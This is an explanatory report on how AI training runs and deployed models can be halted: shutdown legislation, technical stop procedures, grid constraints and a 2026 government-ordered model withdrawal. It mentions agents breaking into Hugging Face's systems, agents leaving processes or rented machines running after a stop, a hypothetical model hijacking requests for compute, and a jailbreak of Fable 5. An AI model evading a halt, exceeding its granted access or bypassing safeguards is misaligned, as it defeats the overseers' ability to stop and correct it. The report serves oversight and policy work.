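# Halting AI training runs and deployments quickly: design and institutional readiness

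## What does it mean to halt an AI system?

Halting an AI system means deliberately stopping something the system is doing or something its developer is doing to it. The target may be a training run, a test, use by the company's own staff, service to the public, or the work of a single copy that holds passwords and can act on other computers. This report covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and stops that take minutes or hours. Such stops became a practical matter in 2026. In June, the United States government ordered Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of them. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. In July, AI agents being tested by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Perez (2026) points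 out in *The Law of Stop* that neither stop rested on a law written for AI. The government used an export-control measure against Anthropic, and Hugging Face's own defences ended the intrusion.

Journalists and legislators mostly discuss halting an AI system under the name "kill switch". Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, defines it as a mechanism that shuts down or disables an AI system when it malfunctions or acts in an unsafe, dangerous or illegal way. Her examples are an emergency shutdown and a control that only revokes the system's internet access. These are very different acts, and different people can perform them. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a model is built and run.

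### From training to action

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a safety bill that the state's governor vetoed, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. At the start of training, the weights are close to random. A program gives the model a piece of text, compares its prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this across trillions of words.

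A training run is the continuous computing job that trains a model. SB 1047 covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. It defined a "computing cluster" as a set of machines connected by a fast network, with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of the minimum size, running constantly at that capacity, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train the smallest covered model. Training would take longer in practice because real clusters run well below their theoretical speed. During the run, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state from which it can resume.

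Developers then train the model further. In fine-tuning, they adjust the weights with additional data. In a reinforcement learning (RL) run, the model attempts tasks, often with tools such as a code interpreter or a web browser. A program scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anyone who halts an RL run may therefore have to stop the actions the model is taking through its tools as well as the training computation.

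Once the weights are ready, the developer copies them onto many servers, which answer requests from app users and, through a programming interface, from other companies' software. Answering requests does not normally change the weights. Each copy runs independently, so switching off one server does not affect the others.

An agent is a model connected to tools and credentials (the passwords and digital keys that open an account or a service), so that its output leads to action. Perez points out that a model asked to send an email only produces a request, and a separate program with access to the email account sends it. That program is conventional software, so an administrator can stop it, whatever the model produces, by revoking the credential, closing the account or cutting the connection. This makes a halt easier to design, but administrators can close only what they control, and code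 that an agent has already placed on someone else's machine may keep running without the agent.

Halting an AI system can mean stopping any of several activities, and each stop leaves others running. Ending a training run stops the weights from changing, but the last checkpoint stays on disk and earlier models stay in service. An evaluation tests what a model can do, and stopping one quickly matters most when the testers have reduced the safeguards and supplied tools, as OpenAI had in July. Halting internal use cuts off the company's employees and its automated research, both of which may have had the model before any customer did. Closing public access still leaves the company able to run the model. Revoking one agent's permissions affects only that agent and whoever depended on it, so it is usually the least disruptive measure and the easiest to order when evidence is limited.

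### Halts, pauses and moratoria

A halt is any deliberate stop of a training run or a deployment, whatever its length. A pause is a halt that is meant to end once stated conditions are met. A company that stops a run until further notice has halted it, but has paused it only if someone has set restart conditions, which state what the company must show before the work resumes.

Withdrawal means removing a deployed model from some or all of its users. In a rollback, the developer replaces the model with an earlier version as a fallback, so users keep a service, though a less capable one. An operator can also plan a graded response, a series of measures that runs from limiting one account to shutting everything down. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, the software firm MuleSoft already sells a graded system for company agents, called "Agent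 Kill Switch", that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account.

A moratorium on AI development differs from a halt because it bans a class of activity for everyone, for a long time or permanently, even if no particular system has gone wrong. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a permanent ban on developing and deploying "superintelligence", by which they meant systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities or are capable enough to dominate humans. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists the plan alongside a kill-switch bill, but the two proposals do different things, and a legislator can consistently support either without the other. A kill-switch law lets a company train whatever it likes, provided it can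 stop. Under a moratorium, the company may not train the forbidden systems at all, but it could still have no quick way to stop the systems it already runs.

Like the moratorium, proposals to slow down concern the speed of the field. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made such a proposal in September 2026 when he called for the industry to pace its development of new capabilities. Perez observes that these proposals leave open how to stop a system already in operation.

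### Why there is no single button

The physical difficulty, according to Axios, is that a strong AI system runs across many servers, so a company can turn off individual servers but has no single switch for the whole system. People who run data centres would not put much weight on this by itself, because a company that controls a thousand servers can send the same command to all of them.

Divided control is the harder problem. The weights may sit in a cloud provider's data centre, a second company may have built the model into its own product, and that company's customer may have given the resulting agent access to a database. According to Perez, the developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each stop part of such a system, but none of them can stop all of it, and nobody, public or private, has the authority to do so. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the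 same difficulty from the customer's side. It asks whether the vendor or the firm's own chief information officer gets to shut off AI embedded in the firm's software.

Jason Rebholz, who runs the security company Evoke, told IT Brew that asking for a universal switch was like asking to shut down the internet globally. The comparison fits AI as a whole better than a single frontier model. A developer that has kept a model's weights private can end all access to it, as Anthropic did in June. But a developer cannot shut down copies of a model whose weights were published or stolen, or undo what an agent has already done.

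### Four questions about any stop

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues that stopping an AI system is a legal and institutional practice, distinct from the device used to switch it off. He divides this practice into four questions.

1. What can people technically interrupt, at what point, how quickly, and with what collateral harm? He calls this technical affordances.
2. Who may interrupt it, under what conditions, and against whose objection? This is interruption authority, or stopping authority.
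3. What evidence is enough to justify the stop? He calls such evidence an epistemic trigger, "epistemic" meaning "to do with knowledge".
4. Whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or contest the stop? This is epistemic standing.

The last two, triggers and standing, are closely related. A smoke alarm is a trigger, while standing determines whether the fire brigade will come out on the word of a child who smells smoke.

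His example is the red button beside an escalator, for which all four questions are easy to answer. Pressing the button stops the steps at once and usually makes riders safer. Anyone present may press it. The evidence for pressing it is a person visibly in trouble, which anyone can recognise without expertise.

A stop button can still fail because nobody presses it. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders went past him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone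 stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents cannot prove that the campaign made the difference. News of the death may have done as much, or the second person may have been luckier in who was nearby. But riders were as free to press the button in February as they were in July, so permission alone was not enough to get the escalator stopped in time.

People can also press an escalator's emergency stop button needlessly, and an abrupt stop can injure riders. Washington's transit authority once chose not to publicise its escalator buttons because it feared pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after a rider whose clothing had caught in an escalator died of strangulation. London's railway byelaws instead punish anyone who activates an emergency system without reasonable cause. Even with a stop this simple, designers have to balance missed stops against false ones, partly through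 signs and fines.

With an AI agent, all four questions become difficult to answer. A halt at one site may leave the activity running at another, and authority is split between companies. Each firm largely judges the evidence about its own system, and a capable system might corrupt that evidence. Knowledge of the danger is scattered among the developer, deployer and user. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) finds much the same gaps in lawmakers' proposals, which leave unclear who orders a halt, what it shuts off and when it is justified.

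### From SB 1047 to the kill-switch debate

California legislators made an early attempt to write AI shutdowns into law. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and a week later Benesch's *California Senator Scott Wiener Introduced New Bill* (2024) described it to the law firm's clients as a kill-switch bill. The text that passed in August defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of any covered model, and all its derivatives (copies and modified versions), under a developer's control. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to be able to carry out a full shutdown "promptly". It also had to take account of the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, and describe in a written protocol the conditions under which it would order one. Operators of computing clusters also had to be able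 to shut down the machines that a customer was using to train or run models.

Because that definition was limited to models "controlled by a developer", it excluded copies that outsiders had downloaded and were running on their own machines. A developer could therefore achieve a full shutdown in the legal sense while its model kept running elsewhere. The bill also didn't specify how soon "promptly" was. Of the issues Perez's questions raise, it covered technical capacity in some detail and the rest thinly. Each developer would have written its own triggers and decided for itself when to stop, though the state's Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

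By 2026 the debate had moved from whether developers must be able to shut down their AI systems to whether the government should be able to order a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress that would give the Department of Homeland Security that power, was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In September, Giella reports, the Senate blocked a separate bill from Senator John Kennedy that would have required developers to install an emergency shutdown mechanism. In California, Governor Newsom released recommendations in November from a panel of experts he had convened. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, they include a power for state officials to order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system.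 Newsom, who had earlier turned down a requirement that developers be able to shut down their systems, was now promoting this state power, though the legislature had not yet acted on it.

Supporters of these measures usually describe them as a way to contain AI. Representative Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the federal bill, says powerful systems must have kill switches because they can go rogue and resist human intervention. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, says there are not yet AI systems that "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down", and wants policymakers to require monitoring instead. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubts that the government could use such a law to deal with an intrusion as it happens. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", where companies meet the legal requirement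 and do no more. Axios reports that researchers do not know whether humans could stop a system designed to evade them.

Together, these objections suggest that a switch is unnecessary for systems that comply and useless against systems that do not. They leave out cases like the escalator at Davis station, which anyone could have stopped with a touch but nobody did. If many AI emergencies are of that kind, the main value of a halting mechanism may lie in institutional readiness, which means having the authority, triggers, procedures, trained people and restart conditions in place before anyone needs them. The dispute is over whether such a mechanism is a way to contain a dangerous system or a way to prepare institutions to act, and whether that preparation would make it worth building even if containment failed.

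## How is a training run stopped, and what does stopping cost?

An engineer can end a training run with a few commands. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a proposal for AI development under direct US government control, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) calls the technical process of pausing a single run "uncomplicated" but expects it to take longer if permission is needed. That description is fair for a run that only computes, but if the model also acts through tools, the engineer has more to shut down. At the largest sites, the power grid also limits how suddenly demand may fall.

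### Ending the job

A frontier training run spreads one calculation over thousands of accelerators, which are specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). At each step, every chip processes its share of the data and then exchanges results with the others before moving on. *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on locating faults in such runs, notes that a step cannot finish if any required participant drops out. An engineer can therefore stop the run without having to stop each machine separately.

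An engineer usually stops a training run through the scheduler, the program that assigns a data centre's machines to jobs. The scheduler signals the training program on every machine to stop. A well-written program finishes its current step, saves a checkpoint and exits. If it has not exited after a set time, the scheduler kills it. The machines then return to a common pool, where the next job in the queue can use them.

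An abrupt stop skips the final save, so the run can resume only from its last periodic checkpoint. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, recommends saving a checkpoint every five to ten minutes for a run on 512 GPUs. The checkpoint holds the weights, the optimiser's running averages (which influence how far each weight moves at the next step), the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generators and a step counter. A developer who kept only the weights could still use the model, but could not continue the run exactly where it left off.

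Where a checkpoint is stored also matters. Writing everything to remote storage is slow, so *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) saves small checkpoints, which record only what has changed, in the memory of each machine and its neighbours. Full copies move to remote storage in the background. The system completes a checkpoint in under ten seconds for models of up to 40 billion parameters. But memory loses its contents when the power goes off, and the next job overwrites it. An operator who releases the machines too soon may lose the newest checkpoints and have to resume from an older remote copy.

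Recovery software can also interfere with a halt. The handbook describes a system that detects an unresponsive machine within ten seconds, drops it from the job and continues with the others in less than two minutes. Switching off a few racks to stop a run may therefore only trigger that recovery. Operators have to send the stop order to the scheduler, with automatic restart turned off, and should then check that the step counter has stopped rising.

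### Stopping a model that uses tools

In a reinforcement learning run, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, generation machines run copies of the model to produce attempts, scoring machines grade the attempts, and training machines adjust the weights. Generation machines hold nothing that the run needs to save, so a failed one can reload the weights and return to work in under a minute. For the same reason, if an operator ends only the training job, copies of the model may continue with the tasks they already have.

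Each attempt typically runs in an environment, such as a virtual machine with files, a command line and perhaps a web browser. The model's commands may start programs that keep running after the program that started them has ended. An agent might leave a script running in the background, schedule a task for the next morning, or use a cloud credential to rent another machine. Switching off the model does not stop any of these. The training cluster's scheduler has no record of a machine rented elsewhere, so it cannot shut that machine down.

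A full stop of such a run therefore takes several actions, and the order matters:

1. Cut the environments' outgoing network connections. This prevents further effects on outside systems and leaves the evidence where it is.
2. Revoke the credentials at the services that issued them. Deleting a key from the environment is not enough, because the agent may have copied it. Some access tokens also keep working until they expire, so the operator may have to ask the service to end open sessions.
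3. End the generation, scoring and training jobs, with automatic restart off.
4. Freeze the environments and copy their disks and memory.
5. Look for leftover processes, scheduled tasks, rented machines and new accounts.
6. Release the worker machines.

An operator can do most of this quickly only if it has already listed the credentials and outside services each run can use. Otherwise, the operator has to reconstruct that list during the emergency, partly from logs of what the agents did.

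### Preserving the evidence

After a halt over the model's behaviour, investigators need to know what the model did, when the behaviour began and whether training was making it more likely, whereas after a hardware failure engineers mainly want to resume the run. Logs can show the model's actions. With saved weights, investigators can run the model again and test whether it repeats them, and copies of the environments reveal files and programs that the logs may not have recorded.

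Routine cleanup deletes much of this material. The handbook recommends keeping only the last three checkpoints and deleting older ones automatically. With a save every five to ten minutes, the oldest is never more than about half an hour old. If agents began misbehaving an hour before anyone noticed, all three checkpoints date from after the misbehaviour began. *SCOUT* describes recovering from technical faults by restarting from the latest checkpoint "known to be complete and clean". For a behavioural problem, a clean checkpoint has to predate the behaviour, and the developer may no longer have one.

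Keeping some checkpoints for longer would fix this but use more storage. *GoCkpt* (2025) reports that Google already saved its PaLM language model in two ways, with snapshots in memory every ten minutes and full saves at specific intervals. The full saves can help an investigation only if the developer keeps them long enough.

Logs can disappear in the same way. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that while training Llama 3, Meta recorded communication between machines in a ring buffer, a fixed-size store where new entries overwrite the oldest. The software copied out the trace data automatically when a communication timed out. This helps in finding hardware faults, but when an operator stops a healthy run because of the model's behaviour, there may not be a timeout to trigger the copying.

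The halt procedure should suspend automatic deletion before cleanup begins. Copying thousands of environments takes time, which can delay stopping an agent that is still active. Cutting the network first avoids most of this problem, because the environments can then be copied later. The saved weights need restricted access because they may include the model that caused the alarm.

### Interruptions are routine

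Large training runs stop and restart often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, or between eight and nine a day. Meta had planned 47 of them, for maintenance such as firmware upgrades or to change the configuration or data. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta traced about 78 per cent of those to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Even so, the run spent more than 90 per cent of its time on useful training. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, and automation handled the other interruptions.

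Bigger clusters fail more often, since one faulty chip can stop the whole job. *TrainMover* (2024) gives an average time to failure of 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 GPUs and 2.7 hours for the Llama 3 job. Jobs fail even more often on cheap cloud machines that the provider can reclaim at any moment. *GoCkpt* cites a cluster of 64 of them that had 127 training failures in 24 hours. People also interrupt runs on purpose. *MoFa* (2025), which models the performance of large training runs, lists retuning settings and reallocating machines among the ordinary reasons.

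At the largest scale, restarting becomes a bigger problem than stopping. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *SPARe* that with more than 100,000 GPUs, restarts can take up most of a run's time. Before loading the checkpoint, the machines have to rebuild the groups through which they exchange results. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case where this rebuilding took 1,000 seconds with 2,048 GPUs.

A developer that halts a run for safety reasons is therefore using mechanisms its engineers rely on every day. But those engineers practise restarting the run as fast as possible. Dealing with a faulty chip gives them no practice in keeping a run stopped, preserving its records or agreeing on when it may resume. The Llama 3 count also comes from pre-training, in which the model takes no actions, so it offers little guidance on how cleanly a developer could close thousands of tool environments.

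### What a halt costs

To illustrate where the cost of a stop comes from, suppose a run uses 100,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. An abrupt stop could come at any point between two checkpoints, so it loses 15 minutes of work on average. The table adds a restart of 1,000 seconds, the time that *FFTrainer* cites for a much smaller cluster.

| Item | Accelerator-hours | Cost |
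|---|---:|---:|
| Work lost in an abrupt stop | 25,000 | $50,000 |
| Restart taking 1,000 seconds | about 27,800 | about $55,600 |
| One idle hour | 100,000 | $200,000 |
| One idle day | 2,400,000 | $4.8 million |
| Two idle weeks | 33,600,000 | $67.2 million |

Keeping a training run stopped for one day costs 96 times as much as the work lost by stopping it. Saving progress every ten minutes would cut the average loss of work to about $16,700, but would not reduce the cost of idle time.

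A halt costs less if the developer can give the machines other work, such as serving an older model to customers or training something unrelated. If that work is worth three-quarters as much as the halted run, the cost of a day's halt drops from $4.8 million to $1.2 million. The developer can't switch immediately, because someone first has to copy any evidence the machines hold. Switching also helps less when the fault is in something that several runs share, such as a badly isolated tool environment, because the developer may have to stop all of them.

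The example leaves out the cost of releasing a product late, which could exceed the computing bill for a company in a close race. It also treats the accelerators as rented. A company that owns its accelerators has already paid for them, so its loss is the value of what they would otherwise have produced, less what the company saves on electricity while they are idle.

On these assumptions, stopping for an hour to check an alarm costs about $306,000, including the lost work and the restart. That is a modest sum for a company running 100,000 accelerators. Each further hour adds $200,000 and increases the pressure to restart before the investigation is finished. A developer can ease that pressure by deciding in advance what other work the machines could do during a stop. The same arithmetic applies to longer stops, such as the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

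### Why the grid limits a sudden stop

A training cluster can drop most of its electricity demand almost instantly. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the power draw of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, falls by 80 per cent within milliseconds when it pauses to communicate. It estimates that a job on 50,000 GPUs might drop from 35 megawatts to 7. At the same rate, the 100,000 accelerators in the cost example would shed 56 megawatts. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on designing data centres and grids together, puts whole AI training campuses at between 300 megawatts and 10 gigawatts, with 2-gigawatt sites already partly in operation.

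Supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment. When a large user stops drawing power, generators briefly produce more than is being used. Their turbines speed up, which raises the frequency of the current, and voltage can rise too. Control systems then cut generation, but turbines take time to respond. Jensen and colleagues give a rate of 10 to 20 megawatts a minute for a fast gas turbine. If frequency or voltage moves too far, protective equipment disconnects generators or customers, which can unbalance the grid further.

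Grid operators have already seen data centres suddenly disconnect from the grid. In July 2024 a transmission line fault caused data centres in Northern Virginia with 1.5 gigawatts of demand to disconnect at once, and operators had to take emergency measures to prevent wider outages. According to Jensen and colleagues, the Texas grid operator has found that losing 2.0 to 2.6 gigawatts of data-centre demand at once could destabilise the state's whole grid. *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, mentions several incidents in 2024 and 2025 in which more than a gigawatt reportedly disconnected.

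Halting one modest site would cause a smaller drop in load, but NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), a guideline from the body that oversees the reliability of North America's grid, treats even an unpredictable drop of 500 megawatts as a possible threat to stable frequency. Jensen and colleagues say large clusters can shed 80 to 95 per cent of their load in a fraction of a second. A 2-gigawatt campus devoted to one run could therefore drop 1.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, more than Virginia lost in 2024. Halting several campuses in the same region would add their drops together. Anyone planning a wider halt, for instance with the chip kill switches proposed in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), would have to allow for the effect on the grid.

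Grid operators' main response is to limit how fast a large user's demand may change. California ISO runs most of the state's grid, and its *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026) would cap the average change at 20 megawatts a minute, measured over ten minutes. The proposal is not in force, but it explicitly covers shutdown. At a steady 20 megawatts a minute, a 300-megawatt site would need 15 minutes to power down and a 2-gigawatt campus would need 100. The proposal lists Alberta's limit for comparison, which is 10 megawatts a minute. The California cap applies to normal operation and exempts automatic responses to electrical faults. An emergency stop that a person orders because of a model's behaviour does not clearly fit either category, so a data centre should agree with its grid operator beforehand on whether the cap applies.

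These times limit how quickly a site's power draw can fall, but an operator can still end the training run at once. The operator can then give the chips meaningless arithmetic to keep them drawing power, and reduce that work gradually. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes dummy computation of this kind, which filled the dips in power during training and reduced performance by less than 3 per cent. Extending this method to wind down a whole 300-megawatt site over 15 minutes would use 37.5 megawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost $3,750 at an assumed $100 per megawatt-hour.

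Dummy work is a weak safeguard in a safety halt because it relies on software running on the machines that the operator wants to shut down. If that software fails, the grid takes the full drop in power demand. Jensen and colleagues avoid this problem by putting a battery and filter at each rack. When the chips stop drawing power, the battery starts charging without any command, so demand on the grid falls gradually. Their 10-kilowatt prototype spread millisecond changes over 30 seconds or more. A 15-minute ramp would need far more storage, up to the same 37.5 megawatt-hours for a 300-megawatt site.

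Developers have reasons to buy such equipment even if they never expect to order a halt, because power draw also swings during normal training. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) examines how repeated swings can set off oscillations among a grid's generators. A site that can smooth those swings has part of what it needs for a controlled shutdown.

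The remaining work is mostly communication. A voluntary NERC guideline recommends that large sites name contacts whom grid operators can reach at any hour, and give notice of big planned changes, with demand forecasts for as little as five minutes ahead. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert issued in May, asks grid planners to find out how fast each computing site can reduce its demand and to study sudden reductions. Grid companies had to acknowledge the alert and report on their progress, but they face no penalty under it for failing to act.

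A halt plan can therefore include a call to the grid operator while the dummy load is still running. If the software cannot be trusted, staff can still open the site's main breakers. This puts the full drop in load on the grid at once, unless batteries absorb it, and erases any checkpoints and environment states still held in memory.

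## How is a deployed model withdrawn within hours?

To withdraw a deployed model, a developer can leave the servers running and have its software stop sending them requests for that model. This puts no strain on the power grid, but it affects far more people than halting a training run does. Customers may have built the model into their products, and other companies may be reselling access to it.

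### Turning requests away

A request to a model first reaches a gateway, a program that checks who sent it and which model it is for. Customers using the programming interface (API) identify themselves with a secret key. The gateway looks up the model in a routing table, which lists the servers that run it, and forwards the request to one of them. To withdraw the model, an administrator changes the table so that the gateway either returns an error or forwards the request to a different model. The change has to reach every gateway in every region, so the administrator should then send test requests from outside to check that none reaches the withdrawn model.

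The same gateway can apply smaller measures. Revoking a key or closing an account shuts out a single customer, though a determined customer may come back under another name. A rate limit caps how many requests a customer can make in an hour. A capability limit removes part of what the model offers, such as web browsing, or blocks certain subjects. Anthropic built such a limit into Claude Fable 5, one of the two models it withdrew in June. As Perez describes, classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests) diverted questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

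Rollback depends partly on how customers request the model. Many use an alias, a general name that the developer can point at whichever version is current. If the developer points the alias at the previous version, those customers move back without changing their code. Customers who request the withdrawn version by its exact name get an error. The previous version also needs enough servers to handle the extra traffic. A developer that has given most of its servers to the new model will need time to load the old weights back onto them.

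Not all users reach a model through its developer's own gateway. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude models through their cloud platforms, where customers have separate accounts and keys. In June, Anthropic had to ask Amazon to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to the copy of Amazon's notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Other firms' products also forward requests to the models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to look for aliases, automatic fallbacks and managed services that might still be sending requests to the suspended models.

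Agents complicate the cut-off because one task can take hundreds of requests, each building on the result of the last. Withdrawing the model stops an agent at its next request, wherever it is in the task. It may have deleted a customer's old records but not yet written the new ones. A developer can instead refuse new tasks and give running ones a few minutes to reach a safe stopping point. That suits a withdrawal for legal reasons, but not one where the agents are doing damage. When the model returns an error, the customer's software may also hand the unfinished task to another model, which carries on with the same instructions and credentials. If the task itself was dangerous, someone still has to revoke those credentials.

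### Measures short of a shutdown

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the measures a developer can take into five groups. The last column of the table shows what each group leaves in place.

| Group | Examples | What users keep |
|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Block particular users or groups, or admit only those on an approved list (an allowlist) | The whole model, for anyone still admitted |
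| Frequency limits | Cap prompts, calls to outside programs, end users, or applications built on the model | The whole model, at lower volume |
| Capability limits | Filter outputs, shorten the text the model can take into account, end customers' fine-tuning, limit autonomous action | Everything else the model can do |
| Use limits | Forbid high-stakes uses, offer narrower versions, cut off tools | The permitted uses |
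| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market, cut its power, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review | Earlier models, unless they may share the fault |

A developer can combine these measures. In one of the paper's examples, someone has used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model available to an allowlist of safety-critical customers, and moves everyone else to the previous generation of the model until it fixes the problem.

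O'Brien and colleagues propose this range partly so that developers will act earlier. A company will wait for strong evidence if its only alternative to full service is shutting the model off, but it can tighten a rate limit on a suspicion and lift it the next day. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which restates the five groups as a spectrum, adds that developers need continuous monitoring and thresholds for when to use them.

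O'Brien and colleagues base their approach to emergency shutdown on nuclear plants, financial markets and lifts, where operators or automatic systems halt operations before a fault becomes a catastrophe. An AI developer might do the same if its model began deceiving people or seeking power, or if someone misused it on a catastrophic scale. They expect a shutdown to hurt customers more than a targeted restriction would. It could break customers' applications, drive them to competitors and, in some industries, lead to deaths. A cautious company would bear the losses from a shutdown while a less cautious rival gained its customers, so they suggest that regulation, industry standards or financial incentives may be needed to offset this disadvantage.

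One invented case shows how long a shutdown could take even at a prepared company. At 1 a.m. a model with internet access begins hijacking other users' requests to gain computing power. About 15 per cent of responses in the first hour have nothing to do with what the user asked, and the share rises to 30 per cent over the next hour. An automatic limit closes the API to all but essential customers once users mark 3 per cent of responses as unsatisfactory. But software consumes most of the bad responses and people see only about a tenth of them, so users can mark at most 1.5 per cent of all responses in the first hour. Ordinary complaints aside, the limit takes effect only when the bad share reaches 30 per cent, at about 3 a.m. Security staff diagnose a hack by 5 a.m., and their team leader orders a full shutdown while the chief executive is asleep. Even with an automatic trigger, a night shift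 and a team leader with permission to act, the company takes at least four hours to halt the model. A lower limit would have taken effect sooner but caused more false alarms.

### Friday, 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of one model on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. It released Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing. That programme lets selected partners use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in their own software. The underlying model was unusually good at finding and exploiting such flaws.

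Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about it. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised it on a call with White House officials about another matter. They referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day.

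One official told Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said in the same report that the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without saying what the threat was. That deadline would have passed at 2:30 p.m. with the models still running.

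The written order came almost three hours later, at 5:21 p.m. according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The 90 minutes therefore came from the phone call, whereas the letter took effect immediately. Bloomberg obtained a copy. According to Herrera and Nolan, the letter required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to any user abroad or any foreign national anywhere. It also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

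IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists a suspension notice that Anthropic posted on its status page at 8:50 p.m. (converted from UTC). Axios reports that users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. The withdrawal was therefore complete between three and a half hours and a little over four and a half hours after the letter. The engineering may have taken much less time, since Anthropic's executives were also arguing with officials after learning that the controls were coming.

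### Why everyone lost access

The order applied to foreign nationals, and Anthropic did not know the nationality of its hundreds of millions of users. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, so the order covered foreign students and engineers in California and Anthropic's foreign staff, as well as users in Paris. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspended both models for all users because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

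Anthropic could have blocked other countries by location, as OpenAI once did to close its service in Italy, but foreign nationals in the United States would have stayed connected. Payment details have the same weakness, because a billing address shows where customers live but not their citizenship.

Anthropic could carry out a narrower order if the order named a customer. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had asked it some weeks earlier to end a telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and that Anthropic had done so quickly.

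### What the two sides claimed

Both sides agree that Amazon reported a bypass, that the government asked Anthropic to take the models down before ordering it to, and that Anthropic left them up. They disagree about how dangerous the bypass was and how reasonably each side behaved.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both Anthropic's account and the government's, as told by David Sacks, an adviser to the administration. Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to pull the model, and that export controls were a last resort. Officials also complained to Axios that the company had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity (*They screwed us*, 2026). The government may also have had another motive. A person familiar with the matter said that officials suspected a China-linked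 group had gained access to Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*).

Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said this revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company's later post added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic says every model it tested could write such code, including its small Haiku 4.5.

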